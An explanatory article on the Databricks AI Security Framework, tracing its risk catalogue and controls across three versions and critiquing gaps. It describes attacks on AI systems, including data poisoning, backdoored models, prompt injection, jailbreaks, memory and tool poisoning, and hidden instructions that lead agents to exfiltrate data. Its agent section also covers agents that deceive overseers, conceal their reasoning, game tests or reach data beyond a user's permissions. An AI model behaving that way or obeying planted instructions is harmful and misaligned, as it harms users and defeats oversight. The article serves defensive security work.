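# The Databricks AI Security Framework (DASF)

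## The first version, 2024: an AI system in twelve components

The Databricks AI Security Framework (DASF) is a free catalogue of security risks to AI systems, with safeguards for each. Databricks, a San Francisco company whose cloud platform other companies use to store data and build AI models, published the first version on 21 March 2024. Three of its employees wrote it: Omar Khawaja, a vice president and field chief information security officer; Arun Pamulapati, a security engineer; and Kelly Albano, a product marketing manager. Their revision, *Databricks AI Security Framework (DASF) Version 1.1*, came out later that year and kept the original's division of an AI system into 12 components with 55 risks.

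The authors say they wrote mostly for Databricks customers, but they hope the paper will also help people on other platforms. Databricks offers it on its website for use with any platform. Under the paper's Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike 4.0 licence, anyone may copy and adapt it, even commercially, if they credit the source and share any adapted version on the same terms.

A risk is something that could go wrong and do damage, and a control is a measure that makes the damage less likely or smaller. DASF numbers both. Risk 1.1 is the first risk of component 1, and the controls have names like DASF 5. Defence in depth means using several controls, so that an attacker who gets past one meets another. For example, the controls against risk 1.1, weak access controls on raw data, include a login with a second factor, a list of permitted network addresses, a private network connection,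 permissions on individual data objects, and logs of what users did. A thief with a stolen password still has to produce the second factor and connect from an approved network, and even then sees only what the password's owner could see.

### Why Databricks wrote it

Khawaja and colleagues base the framework on the claim that people who break into AI systems mostly use simple means. Someone who wants a company's customer records seldom needs to attack its model mathematically when a stolen password or a known bug in the underlying software will do. If this is right, a company that protects only the model, or only its endpoint (the address where other programs send the model requests), has left the easier routes open. The authors call the real-world evidence for this abundant, but they cite no incident or study where they make the claim. The claim is plausible, but a reference would have helped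 because the whole breadth of the catalogue depends on it.

The other half of the argument is about the defenders. Data scientists used to work much like researchers, reporting to executives. They rarely spoke to the security team, which did little harm until their models became products. As a result, Khawaja wrote in Security Magazine's *AI security for CISOs* (2024), many chief information security officers (CISOs) could not tell testing data from validation data. He compared their task to being told to "secure the building" without knowing how many floors it had. He had also watched them argue at length over whether securing AI differs from securing other software. He thought the controls looked much alike, but that security teams did not know where to apply them.

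Other guidance existed before DASF. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) from NIST, the US standards institute, sets out a general process for identifying, assessing and reducing the risks of AI. MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base run by the nonprofit MITRE, catalogues the techniques that attackers use against machine learning systems. Khawaja thought that guidance from NIST and others organised the risks well at a high level but did not tell technical staff what to do. DASF borrows from both NIST and MITRE, and uses ATLAS's names for some attacks. Its own contribution is to divide a generic AI system into parts that security engineers and data scientists can both refer to.

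### The four stages

The 12 components follow the path of data through a system, and the authors group them into four stages. (Databricks added a thirteenth component, for AI agents, in 2026.)

| Stage | Components | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Data operations | 1 raw data, 2 data preparation, 3 datasets, 4 catalogue and governance | 19 |
| Model operations | 5 algorithm, 6 evaluation, 7 model, 8 model management | 14 |
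| Deployment and serving | 9 inference requests, 10 inference responses | 15 |
| Operations and platform | 11 machine learning operations, 12 platform | 7 |

Data operations covers the work done before a model is trained. A company collects raw data, cleans it, and turns it into features, the measurable attributes a model uses. It then splits the data into a training set, a validation set for tuning and a test set for the final check. A catalogue records which data and models exist, where they came from and who may use them. The DASF lists more risks for this stage than for any other, which is consistent with its position that attacks on the learning algorithm generally matter much less than attacks on the data.

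Data poisoning, risk 3.1, shows why they think so. An attacker who can change the training data can change what the model learns without touching the model. Suppose a bank trains a fraud detector on past payments, and a dishonest employee relabels some fraudulent payments of one kind as legitimate. After the bank retrains the detector, it tends to let that kind through. DASF lists this variant separately as label flipping (3.3). The tampering can happen in the raw data, during preparation or in the finished datasets, so a check at only one of these points can miss it.

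A less obvious entry in the same stage is 1.8, "data legal". Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation can require a company to delete a person's data. Deleting a row from a table is easy, but a model trained on that row carries traces of it in its weights, the numbers set during training, and there is often no way to remove those traces. DASF's remedy is to delete the record and retrain the model.

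In model operations, a company builds a model or gets one from someone else, evaluates it, and tracks its versions. Khawaja and colleagues distinguish offline systems, which are trained once and then stay fixed, from online systems, which keep learning while in use. Online systems are more exposed because every new input is another chance to poison them.

Risk 7.1 is a backdoored model, which behaves normally until its input contains a trigger that the attacker chose. For example, a downloaded image classifier might recognise every road sign correctly except those with a particular sticker. The attacker picks a trigger that is rare in normal use, so an ordinary test set will rarely contain it, and good test scores don't rule out a backdoor. The downloaded files may also hide conventional malicious code that sends data out once the model is running. The DASF compares using an outside model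 to running an unknown program file. It advises treating models as untrusted code by scanning them, isolating them and restricting their outgoing connections.

In model inversion (risk 8.4), an attacker uses a model to recover information about its training data. One method starts with model theft (8.2). The attacker sends the model many legitimate queries, records the answers, and trains a copy on the pairs. The attacker can then use the copy to work out features or details of the original training data. If that data consisted of medical records, patients lose their privacy even though nobody broke into the database. The framework lists inversion again as risk 9.2, with much the same description, because the queries arrive through the serving stage.

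Serving a model means letting users and programs send it requests and receive its responses. The best-known risk is prompt injection (9.1), in which a user types text meant to change the model's behaviour, for instance to make it reveal its hidden instructions. Risk 9.9 covers the indirect form. Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from documents fetched for the query. An attacker who can edit one of those documents can plant instructions in it, and the model may follow them when an innocent user asks a question. Risk 9.10 can arise without an attacker, when a company connects a chatbot to its document store without carrying over the access rules. The chatbot may then summarise the salary file for users who aren't allowed to read it.

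The DASF gives its firmest advice for this stage under model breakout (9.3), where an attacker uses crafted input to make a model act on systems it should not reach. It recommends treating all output of a language model as potentially malicious and checking it before any other program acts on it. Risk 10.2, on the response side, is an old network attack applied to models, in which someone intercepts the model's answer on its way to the recipient and reads or changes it. The division between requests and responses is not very tidy, since hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce, are listed under requests.

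The last stage contains the two components that the rest of the system runs on. Component 11 has a single risk, the lack of a repeatable process for moving models from development through testing to production. Without one, staff under pressure skip security steps. Component 12 is the platform, and its six risks are unpatched vulnerabilities, no penetration testing (hiring people to attack the system and report what they find), no incident response, insiders with too much access, careless software development and lack of legal compliance. Databricks carries out most of the matching controls itself, including its policy of fixing critical vulnerabilities within 14 days. A customer cannot implement that control and can only choose a vendor that has it. A company on another platform can ask its supplier about it.

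### Ordinary failings beside attacks on models

Many of the risks are routine problems of data management and security. Stale data (1.9), missing access logs (1.10), unclassified data (1.2) and nearly all of component 12 would also be problems for a company with no AI model.

The DASF has a reason for including these chores beyond consistency with its view of attackers. The bank cannot find out who relabelled the payments without access logs, and it cannot return to the clean copy without versioned data (1.5). A data engineer who sees these chores in the same list as poisoning can see what they are for, and a security team can recognise a good share of the list as work it already knows how to do.

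The 55 risks in version 1.1 include attacks such as model theft, missing safeguards such as absent logs, and faults such as hallucination that need no attacker. The framework gives none of them a likelihood or a severity, so a late data feed, which an attacker may cause on purpose, counts the same as a backdoored model. Three titles also appear twice: model inversion, ineffective storage and encryption, and discovery of a model's ontology, meaning the range of things it can recognise or output. The total therefore reflects how finely the framework divides the subject and does not measure how dangerous AI systems are.

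The scope of the list is also unclear. Khawaja and colleagues exclude several newer attacks, including side-channel attacks, which read secrets from a machine's physical behaviour, and adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to fool a model. But their description of model breakout relies on adversarial examples, as does part of the entry on prompt injection.

### Where the risks came from, and the first reviews

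Most of the material came from Databricks customers. The team drew on the kinds of model that customers deployed, the questions and questionnaires they sent, security reviews of their installations, surveys, and in-person workshops with CISOs. Khawaja said in Security Magazine that more than 100 CISOs and 15 AI experts gave input. The team also read existing frameworks, including those from NIST, MITRE and OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software flaws.

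This is a good way to learn what security chiefs worry about, but a weaker way to learn what attackers do. The whitepaper has no figures on how many customers raised a given risk or suffered from it. The customers are also companies with large stores of their own data, which may partly explain why data operations has the longest list.

Version 1.1 sets 59 controls, numbered DASF 1 to DASF 59, against the 55 risks. The numbering has at least one error. The entry on penetration testing (12.2) refers to DASF 39 as "penetration testing and bug bounty", but in the list of controls DASF 39 is the incident response team, and its description does not mention penetration testing. Databricks (2025) replaced this edition with version 2.0, which has 62 risks.

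Security practitioners who wrote about the first version liked it. Less than four weeks after the launch, Chris Hughes, who runs the security firm Aquia, called it "an excellent resource" in *CISO Take on Databricks AI Security Framework (DASF) for AI Risk Management* (2024). His only possible reservation was that many of the operations and platform risks apply to digital businesses in general. Resilient Cyber's *Leveraging an AI Security Framework* is a newsletter version of almost the same text, so the two count as one opinion. It adds that organisations have long struggled with several of these basics. Hughes walks through the components but does not report trying the framework on a real system. The number of model operations risks varies by source. Hughes counts 15, Khawaja's article gives 13, and the list in version 1.1 has 14.

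The whitepaper also prints praise from eight outside specialists, including Diana Kelley of the security company Protect AI, Ebrima Ceesay of Capital One and Hasan Yasar of Carnegie Mellon University. All eight appear in its list of reviewers and contributors, and Protect AI sells one of the security tools that the paper points readers to. Kelley expected DASF to help close the knowledge gap between machine learning and security experts, which was the paper's aim, but her comment is a prediction, and she helped with the document.

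## Version 2.0, 2025: from risks to controls

Databricks announced version 2.0 on 12 February 2025, according to *Towards Secure AI Week 6*, a news digest from the AI security company Adversa AI. The 12 components stayed the same. By its own count, Databricks added seven risks and five controls, and mapped risks and controls to ten outside standards. It also released the compendium, a spreadsheet whose worksheets help a team find the entries that apply to its system.

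The new edition also covers compound AI systems, which combine several models, tools and data pipelines. One example is an assistant that searches a company's documents, passes the results to a language model and then looks up an order. Databricks borrows the term from a blog by the Berkeley AI Research lab. Such a system has to keep track of a task over several steps, which gives an attacker more places to interfere.

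### The seven new risks

| Stage | Risks in 1.1 | Risks in 2.0 | New in 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data operations | 19 | 20 | 1.11 compromised third-party datasets |
| Model operations | 14 | 15 | 6.3 lack of interpretability and explainability |
| Deployment and serving | 15 | 19 | 9.11 access through the inference API, 9.12 jailbreaks of language models, 9.13 excessive agency, 10.6 sensitive data in a model's answers |
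| Operations and platform | 7 | 8 | 12.7 initial access |

Four of the seven new risks concern models in use, so that stage now has almost as many risks as data operations. In a jailbreak, an attacker words a prompt to make a model ignore its restrictions. Excessive agency means that an AI system takes actions its developer never intended, usually because it has too many permissions or too little supervision.

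Some of the new entries overlap with old ones or with each other. Databricks defines a jailbreak as a kind of prompt injection, which was already risk 9.1. Risks 9.11 and 12.7 describe steps in an attack more than faults in a system. Risk 9.11 covers an attacker who uses legitimate access to a model to study it or prepare a more serious attack, and 12.7 covers any way an attacker gets in. Risk 6.3 is that nobody can explain why a model gave an answer. This can happen without an attacker, but it makes poisoned data and other tampering harder to notice.

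### Sixty-four controls or sixty-seven

The February 2025 whitepaper lists 64 controls, numbered DASF 1 to DASF 64 without a gap. This total matches Adversa AI's count and the sum of version 1.1's 59 controls and five new ones. However, in the later extension for AI agents, Databricks (2026) uses a figure of 67 for version 2.0. That figure fits the later total of 73, since daily.dev, a news aggregator for programmers, counts six new controls in version 3.0. Databricks may have added three controls between the two papers.

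The five new controls are a limit on the number of queries (DASF 60), security training (61), network segmentation (62), software updates (63) and limits on what models and agents can reach (64). Most of these are ordinary security practices. Under DASF 64, the company applies the old rule of least privilege to an AI system, giving it its own identity and only the permissions its task needs. DASF 61 isn't linked to any risk, so readers who look up controls by risk in the whitepaper won't find it.

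### An entry, field by field

Risk 1.11, compromised third-party datasets, is a good example because its entry is short. The entry begins by describing the risk, in which an attacker poisons a dataset, or a copy of a well-known one, publishes it and waits for somebody to train a model on it.

The framework then lists the controls and briefly explains how each applies to this risk. DASF 5 restricts who can read or change data. DASF 7 runs automatic quality checks, which may catch odd records before they reach the training set. DASF 11 records where data came from and what happened to it on the way, and DASF 17 records which data went into which model. A company that learns of a poisoned dataset can use the last two to find the models it has to retrain, though they won't prevent the attack.

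The last field lists which of six deployment models the risk applies to: predictive models, RAG applications, fine-tuned models, pretrained models, foundation models and external models. A predictive model is the traditional kind, such as a fraud detector trained on a company's own tables. An external model runs on someone else's servers, and the company only sends it requests. This field saves a good deal of work, because a company that trains no models can skip many of the training risks.

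Each control has its own entry. The entry for DASF 17, for example, lists the risks it addresses, describes the Databricks feature that implements it, and links to instructions for Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also gives a control category, which indicates how much work the customer should expect. Of the 64 controls, 16 are out-of-the-box, meaning they are on by default. Another 12 are configuration controls, which require changing a setting, and 35 are implementation controls, which the customer has to adapt to its own needs. The remaining control, on training, has its own category.

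Version 2.0 also documents shared responsibility, the division of work between Databricks and the customer. For example, Databricks staffs the incident response team (DASF 39), but a customer that wants two-factor login (DASF 1) has to connect its own login system.

Version 2.0 links risks to controls and controls back to risks, which makes the links easy to check, and they don't always match. The entry for DASF 17 lists risk 9.11, but the entry for risk 9.11 doesn't list DASF 17. Version 2.0 also repeats the penetration testing error from version 1.1, although DASF 38, the control that does cover such tests, is listed under risk 12.1. These mistakes are small, but a team that follows the links without checking them will repeat them.

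### Mapping to other standards

Many companies already report to auditors or regulators against other frameworks or standards, and the compendium is meant to spare them from starting again. Databricks names MITRE ATLAS and the older, related ATT&CK, which covers attacks on ordinary computer systems, along with OWASP's top-ten lists for language models and machine learning. It also names standards from NIST, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and HITRUST, a certification body. Adversa AI mentions the EU AI Act as well.

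Databricks links risk 9.6, the discovery of a model's ontology through repeated queries, to the ATLAS technique of the same name, AML.T0013. An analyst who finds that technique in a report on an attack can look up risk 9.6 in DASF and find 15 controls that a Databricks administrator can use against the attack.

A link of this kind means only that two entries deal with the same subject. A law may require documents, deadlines or tests that no DASF control includes. Databricks warns that using a control "does not guarantee compliance with any particular set of regulatory requirements". It adds that the material may contain errors and advises readers to consult security and legal experts.

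In July 2025 Databricks published a companion to DASF, the Databricks AI Governance Framework, on the wider question of how an organisation should run its AI work. The 2026 extension includes an appendix on it.

### From a use case to a list of controls

On its download page, Databricks promises a risk profile in four easy steps. A team names its business use case and picks a deployment model. It enters these in a worksheet, along with the datasets and people involved, and the compendium returns a list of controls. The team then reviews the list against its risk appetite, or how much risk it will accept, and puts the controls in place.

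The whitepaper's summary describes a slightly longer process, in which the team selects the most relevant risks and identifies the threats behind each one before choosing controls. Identifying the threats is worth the extra work because a risk such as "Insufficient access controls" is too vague until someone writes down who might gain access to which data.

In an invented example, an online furniture shop wants a chatbot that answers customers' questions about deliveries and returns. The chatbot will draw on the shop's help pages and records of earlier support conversations. The use case is generative AI and the deployment model is RAG. The people involved include the support manager, the engineers who run the document store and the security team. Many risks apply, but four are enough to show the method.

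| Risk | Threat to the chatbot | Controls listed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 insufficient access controls | A contractor opens the support records directly | DASF 1–5, 51, 55, 59 |
| 9.1 prompt injection | A customer types instructions that make the chatbot promise a refund | DASF 1–5, 24, 30–32, 37, 46, 54, 56, 60 |
| 9.10 accidental exposure of unauthorised data | The search fetches another customer's conversation and the model answers from it | DASF 1–5, 16, 46, 55, 57–59 |
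| 10.6 sensitive data output | The chatbot repeats a card number that someone once typed into a support chat | DASF 31, 32, 37, 54, 58, 60 |

Many controls appear more than once, so the four lists contain 20 different controls, almost a third of the catalogue. On Databricks, four of them are on by default, seven need to be configured, and nine need implementation work.

The team can shorten this list. DASF 59 provides clean rooms, in which several companies analyse data together without exposing it to one another, but the shop has no partners for such analysis. DASF 3 restricts access to approved network addresses, which works for the shop's staff but not for customers, who write from anywhere. DASF 30 encrypts the model, which does not protect against malicious instructions from a customer who is allowed to use the chatbot.

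DASF 58, which filters rows and masks columns in a table, is probably the most useful control for risk 9.10. After the customer logs in, the application passes her identity to the search. The filter returns only her conversations, and the model composes its answer from those. Another customer's address never reaches the model, so no prompt can extract it. This only works if the application passes on the customer's identity. If the chatbot searches under a single account that can read everything, a filter based on that account will let everything through.

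DASF 54, AI guardrails, is a second line of defence that checks requests and answers for harmful content, personal data or forbidden topics, and replaces a bad answer with a standard message. Guardrails have to detect the problem in free text, so they will miss some cases. They may also block a customer who only wants to confirm her own address. DASF 60 limits how many requests each user can send, which slows down someone trying one injection after another. DASF 37 records requests and answers so that staff can investigate later, but the record is a new store of customer data and needs its own permissions.

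The example also shows that the controls a team selects depend heavily on which risks it chooses. DASF 64, which limits what a model can reach, looks like an obvious control for this chatbot, but it is missing from all four lists because Databricks attaches it only to jailbreaks (9.12) and excessive agency (9.13). The shop should also add risk 9.9, because a customer could plant instructions in a support conversation that the chatbot later retrieves for somebody else. The method is useful for teams that know enough to notice such gaps, which a team relying on the lists alone could miss.

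### Priorities without likelihoods

Databricks writes that it ranks the controls for each risk by priority, from the perimeter of the system inwards to the data. That is a reasonable order for building defences, but the whitepaper reports no measurements of how much each control reduces the risk.

Version 2.0 probably does not rank the controls, since every list runs in numerical order. Under risk 1.4, version 1.1 listed two encryption controls before access permissions, as DASF 8, 9 and 5. Version 2.0 lists them as 5, 8 and 9, and Databricks gives no reason for the change. The lists often seem to start at the perimeter because logins and network restrictions have the lowest numbers. Under prompt injection, though, encryption of the model comes well before guardrails.

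Some of the lists of controls are also short. Label flipping (3.3) has three controls: access permissions, encryption of stored data and encryption of data in transit. The bank employee who relabels fraudulent payments may have permission to edit them, and the system decrypts the data for him, so none of the three controls stops him unless the bank narrows his permissions. The entry for data poisoning in general (3.1) has 12 controls, including quality checks and audit logs that might expose him, so it helps to read both entries.

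In version 2.0, Databricks adds possible impacts for each risk and divides them into initial AI impacts and business impacts. It says this follows FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a method for expressing security risks in financial terms. FAIR separates primary losses, such as the cost of repairing a system, from secondary losses caused by outsiders' reactions, such as fines or customers leaving.

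But FAIR also requires an estimate of how often a loss is likely to happen, and DASF still gives no likelihoods. The furniture shop can learn from DASF that prompt injection and unpatched software are both risks, but it has to find its own estimates to decide which to spend money on first. Databricks would have trouble supplying general figures, because the likelihood depends on the system and on who wants to attack it, but even a rough scale or a count of known incidents would have helped.

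### Attacks outside the scope

Version 2.0 keeps the exclusions from version 1.1: evasion attacks and other adversarial examples, side-channel attacks, rowhammer attacks (which corrupt a computer's memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring cells), and energy-latency attacks (which use inputs chosen to make a model do as much computation as possible). Databricks calls all of these "nascent" and says it may reconsider if they become material.

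Evasion is the most serious omission. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the input, not the training data or the model. A fraudster might split a payment or alter its timing until the bank's detector lets it through. Models built to catch adversaries, such as fraud detectors and spam filters, face this problem routinely, and researchers have studied adversarial examples for more than a decade. The omission matters little to the furniture shop, but a bank that uses DASF needs another source of guidance on evasion.

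Databricks also doesn't follow the exclusion strictly. The entry on denial of service (9.7) covers inputs that attackers design to waste computing power, which is very close to an energy-latency attack. The overlap with adversarial examples in version 1.1 is still there. Readers therefore can't tell from the note alone which attacks the controls are meant to cover.

### Use on other platforms

In version 2.0, Databricks calls the controls "platform-agnostic" and says a company can implement them on any data and AI platform, a stronger claim than it made in version 1.1. It also removed its name from the title of the controls chapter and moved the long account of its products to an appendix. The descriptions of the individual controls still refer mostly to Databricks products.

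The claim holds for DASF 58. Its description refers to Unity Catalog, the Databricks system for managing permissions, but it also explains that the control limits a query to rows that meet a condition and uses a function to hide the contents of chosen columns. Other database systems have similar features, so an engineer can use the same idea there without much trouble.

DASF 48 calls for a "hardened" runtime for machine learning, meaning a software environment made more resistant to attack. Its description covers automatic set-up, ready-made libraries, cost management and a better user interface, but doesn't explain what has been hardened or against what. A company on another platform would have to guess that it should remove unneeded software and keep the rest patched.

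The dependence on particular products also affects some Databricks customers. The whitepaper gives no Google Cloud product reference for 14 of the 64 controls. If the furniture shop ran Databricks on Google Cloud, it would find no instructions for four of its 20 controls, including the guardrails.

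## Version 3.0, 2026: risks and controls for AI agents

In March 2026 Databricks added a thirteenth component to DASF, for AI agents, with 35 risks and six controls. The compendium lists them as version 3.0. An agent is an AI system that plans, calls tools and acts towards a goal on a user's behalf. The 2025 edition already had an entry for excessive agency (9.13), but most of its risks concern systems that answer a request and then stop.

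### From answering to acting

A RAG system such as the furniture shop's chatbot runs one search of documents the shop has chosen, then gives one answer. If the search finds nothing useful, the customer gets a poor answer and nothing else happens.

An agent works in a loop, which Databricks divides into four steps: plan, act, observe and refine. Suppose the shop replaces its chatbot with an agent that can look up orders, query the courier and issue refunds. A customer writes that her table hasn't arrived. The agent breaks the request into smaller tasks (plan), looks up the order (act) and reads the result (observe). The table left the warehouse two weeks ago, so the agent decides to query the courier (refine). It repeats the loop until it has an answer or runs out of things to try.

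The developer therefore no longer fixes in advance which data a request will access. If the order lookup comes back empty, the agent may try a staff database that it can also open and show the customer what it finds, even without a bug or an attacker. Databricks calls this problem "Discovery and Traversal". The user effectively gets the agent's permissions instead of her own. None of the 35 numbered risks has this name, so a team that wants controls for it has to look under privilege compromise (13.3) or confused deputy (13.17).

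Databricks somewhat overstates the contrast between agents and RAG. It describes the risk of privilege escalation in a RAG system as minimal, yet risk 9.10 in its own catalogue is about a RAG chatbot that shows people documents they aren't allowed to read. Agents make that problem worse because they can search more places. Their ability to change things, for example by paying out a refund, is new.

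### How agents reach their tools

Developers used to write a separate connection for every tool an agent needed. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that replaces these connections with a common one. A server offers a tool or data source, and a client inside the agent's software connects to it. If the courier runs an MCP server for tracking parcels, any shop with an MCP-compatible agent can use it.

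MCP standardises the connection but leaves most of the security to the organisations that use it. Databricks notes that MCP doesn't supply permission boundaries, audit trails or a way to pass on the user's identity. If the shop's agent looks up a parcel on the courier's server, the shop and the courier have to make sure between them that the parcel belongs to the customer who asked.

Because the client and the server can fail separately, and often belong to different companies, Databricks divides the new risks into three groups.

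| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Agent core, 13.1–13.15 | Memory poisoning, tool misuse, privilege compromise, resource overload, cascading hallucinations, goal manipulation, misaligned and deceptive behaviour, untraceable actions, impersonation, overwhelmed human reviewers, code attacks, poisoned messages between agents, rogue agents, human attacks on multi-agent systems, manipulation of users |
| MCP server, 13.16–13.25 | Prompt injection, confused deputy, tool poisoning, exposed credentials, insecure configuration, supply chain attacks, excessive permissions, data exfiltration, context spoofing, insecure communication |
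| MCP client, 13.26–13.35 | Malicious servers, insecure credential storage, deceptive interfaces, insufficient server validation, data leakage, excessive permission granting, code execution, insecure communication handling, session failures, poor patching |

Several client risks mirror server risks. For example, risk 13.22 is a server requesting too many permissions, and risk 13.31 is a client granting too many. Listing both helps when different teams run the server and the client, but the 35 entries describe fewer than 35 separate problems.

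### Risks in the agent core

Memory poisoning (13.1) means planting false information in an agent's memory. A customer might tell the shop's agent that the manager has approved refunds without a return, and ask it to save this for next time. The saved note can influence decisions weeks later, possibly for other customers, whereas an ordinary prompt injection stops having an effect when the conversation ends.

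Databricks lists 17 controls against this risk. The most specific is DASF 72, which keeps the agent's memory in a protected store instead of an insecure outside database. That stops a stranger from editing the notes directly, but it doesn't stop the agent from using its own valid permissions to write a false note. The shop would also need to limit what the agent may remember, or check each note before the agent relies on it.

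Risk 13.10, "Overwhelming Human in the Loop", concerns people who approve an agent's actions. An attacker can exploit approval fatigue by sending so many requests that the reviewer stops reading them, or by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. Limiting the number of requests (DASF 60) helps when there are too many, but is less useful against a single bad refund in a normal day's work. In that case, a shop would do better to require approval only for refunds above a certain amount, so that the reviewer has few enough cases to read properly.

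Misaligned and deceptive behaviour (13.7), the entry closest to AI safety research, covers agents that take harmful or forbidden actions, act against their declared purpose, or conceal their reasoning and actions from users and operators. Databricks lists 21 controls, more than for any other agent risk, but many were designed for a different problem. Two-factor login (DASF 1) and lists of approved network addresses (DASF 3) keep outsiders out but have no effect on an agent that the company itself has let in.

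Limits on what the agent can reach (DASF 64) and on its outgoing connections (DASF 56) are more useful, since they work regardless of what the agent is trying to do. The platform also logs the agent's tool calls, so an investigator can find a refund that the agent never mentioned, provided the agent can't edit the log. DASF 65 adds tracing, a record of the steps between the request and the answer. Veuve, Khawaja and colleagues write in *Agentic AI Security*, the post that launched version 3.0, that tracing captures why an agent acted. That is too optimistic for this risk, because a trace contains the reasoning that the model wrote down, and an agent that conceals its reasoning may write down something else.

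Evaluation (DASF 45 and 49) and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour (DASF 38), suit the risk better because they test what the agent does. However, the entry for DASF 38 describes tests that Databricks runs on models it develops, so the shop would have to arrange tests of its own agent, and a deceptive agent might behave well during them. Access controls and logs can limit the damage and help the shop discover it, but they can't show that an agent is honest. The entry also assumes that some input triggers the behaviour, although a model could pursue the wrong goal without an attacker.

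### Risks in MCP servers and clients

An agent chooses among its tools by reading a short plain-language description of each. In tool poisoning (13.18), an attacker puts instructions for the agent into a tool's description, or publishes a tool under a name that resembles a trusted one. For example, an attacker might add an instruction to a parcel tracker's description so that the agent includes the customer's full address and phone number in every query. The customer never sees the instruction, and the tracker still returns the right delivery date.

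The shop can't rely on reading the tool's description once, before connecting it. Risk 13.21, supply chain attacks, includes the "rug pull", in which the maintainer of a trusted server later changes it for the worse. The shop has to watch the server for changes or run a copy that it controls.

Databricks calls prompt injection (13.16) the most critical MCP risk. DASF rarely ranks one risk above others. Databricks supports this ranking by listing possible consequences, such as stolen data, but gives no figures.

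On the client side, an agent may connect to a malicious server that imitates a real one (13.26). The server's response can then contain code that runs on the client's machine (13.32). Risk 13.28 concerns what users see, because human approval offers little protection if the person approving doesn't know what the action is. For example, a dialog might ask a member of staff to let the agent "check an order" when the tool can also cancel it.

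### The lethal trifecta

Many of these risks become serious only in combination. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) named three abilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The danger arises because language models can't reliably tell their owner's instructions from instructions inside a document they are reading.

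Willison's example of an MCP server with all three abilities is one for GitHub, where programmers share code. It could read public issues, which anyone can file, and it could also read private code and publish proposed changes. An attacker could file an issue with instructions that lead the agent to copy private code into a public proposal. Willison partly blames MCP, because it encourages people to combine tools from different sources, and no single vendor is responsible for the combination.

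Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can communicate externally or change something outside the conversation, such as a file or an account. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent.

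Meta's third property is broader than Willison's, so it covers a customer who tricks the furniture shop's agent into paying a false refund, which loses the shop money even though no data is stolen. Willison later argued in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that the rule still allows too much, because it permits an agent to combine untrusted input with the power to change state, and those two can do harm even without private data. The refund agent, for example, doesn't need access to private data to pay the wrong person.

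In the 2026 paper, Databricks defines the trifecta as access to privileged information, ingestion of untrusted input and the ability to act. This is close to Meta's version.

### The sales query that exposes executive pay

Databricks illustrates the trifecta with an internal agent that has two tools. One reads revenue tables, which ordinary staff may see, and the other reads restricted personnel data. An employee with ordinary access asks the agent to summarize third-quarter revenue and give context on how executive pay affects operating margins.

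The agent works out that it needs both tools, and it has permission to use them. It queries one and then the other without asking anyone, and returns a summary that includes pay figures the employee isn't allowed to see, with no sign that anything went wrong.

This failure is realistic, but it doesn't match the definition Databricks gives just before it. The agent does have privileged access, but the example replaces the capability to act with the lack of a human checkpoint. The agent alters no records and sends the figures only to the employee who asked. The untrusted input is that employee's own question, which may have been innocent, and no outsider has planted instructions.

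The example is mainly about permissions. If the agent used the employee's permissions instead of its own, the personnel tool would return nothing and the rest of the chain wouldn't matter. Databricks mentions this fix and also suggests a confirmation step or a check of the user's intent before the agent picks a tool. Either could work, but a reviewer can make a mistake and a program can misjudge intent, while a database that rejects the query doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. Meta states that the Rule of Two isn't sufficient against excessive privileges, which are the problem here.

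An agent with a human checkpoint still has all three conditions of the trifecta, which are private data, untrusted input and the power to act. Under Meta's rule, approval is the safeguard for such an agent. A reader who learns the trifecta from this example could wrongly conclude that the checkpoint removes one of the conditions.

### A better example from the same company

Databricks had already published a guide to prompt injection in agents, which includes an example that fits the definition. In the example, an agent called Social Gauge helps a retailer follow opinion about its products. It reads social media posts and combines them with customer records. An attacker publishes a post with hidden instructions for the agent to fetch financial data and then send it out or alter it.

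The guide lists nine controls against this attack. Four restrict the data the agent can reach or return. The most important one has the agent act with the permissions of the person using it, so a hijacked agent can't open financial data that the marketing employee can't open. Two deal with the untrusted posts: a filter that looks for injected instructions and a registry of tested system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). The other three limit the agent's internet connections, the places it can store data, and its access to production data from a development environment.

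The company also tested the filters by running a few hundred malicious prompts from Garak, Nvidia's open-source testing tool, against Llama 4 Maverick, a language model from Meta. Putting separate filter models in front of the model cut the attacks' success rate by more than 90% in all three categories tested.

That is a large improvement, and one of the few measurements connected with any DASF control. But the guide gives only the reduction, not the success rates, so readers can't tell how many attacks still worked. It also doesn't report how often the filters blocked harmless messages. Garak's prompts are public, and a determined attacker can keep rewording a prompt until one gets through. Willison objects to such products in general for this reason, writing that in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade". Databricks accepts that its filters won't stop every attack. The shop should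 use a filter, but set the agent's permissions on the assumption that the filter will sometimes fail.

### The six new controls

| Control | What it provides | Agent risks listed |
|---|---|---|
| DASF 68 | MCP servers that Databricks hosts and manages | 19 |
| DASF 69 | Secure hosting for a customer's own or third-party MCP servers | 17 |
| DASF 70 | Managed connections to MCP servers elsewhere | 14 |
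| DASF 71 | A register of agents, with a record of each version's code and settings | 14 |
| DASF 72 | Protected storage for an agent's memory | 2 |
| DASF 73 | A register of prompts, with versions and tests | 5 |

Half of the new controls cover running or connecting to MCP servers through Databricks, so they are harder to apply on other platforms than a general rule such as least privilege.

Veuve and colleagues say the six new controls include "least privilege, sandboxing, and human oversight", but none of the eight controls they then discuss by number is among the new ones (DASF 68 to 73). Access permissions, isolation, guardrails and attribute-based access rules (DASF 5, 34, 54 and 57) were already in version 1.1, and version 2.0 added network segmentation and limits on agents (DASF 62 and 64). One box in the paper also refers to "seven new mitigation controls (DASF 68–73)", although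 that range contains six.

The remaining two controls in the post's list are tracing (DASF 65) and human feedback (DASF 66). Neither was in the February 2025 whitepaper, nor was federated authentication (DASF 67), which lets software log in without a stored password. The 2026 paper doesn't count any of the three as new. Version 2.0 has two different totals because of these three controls.

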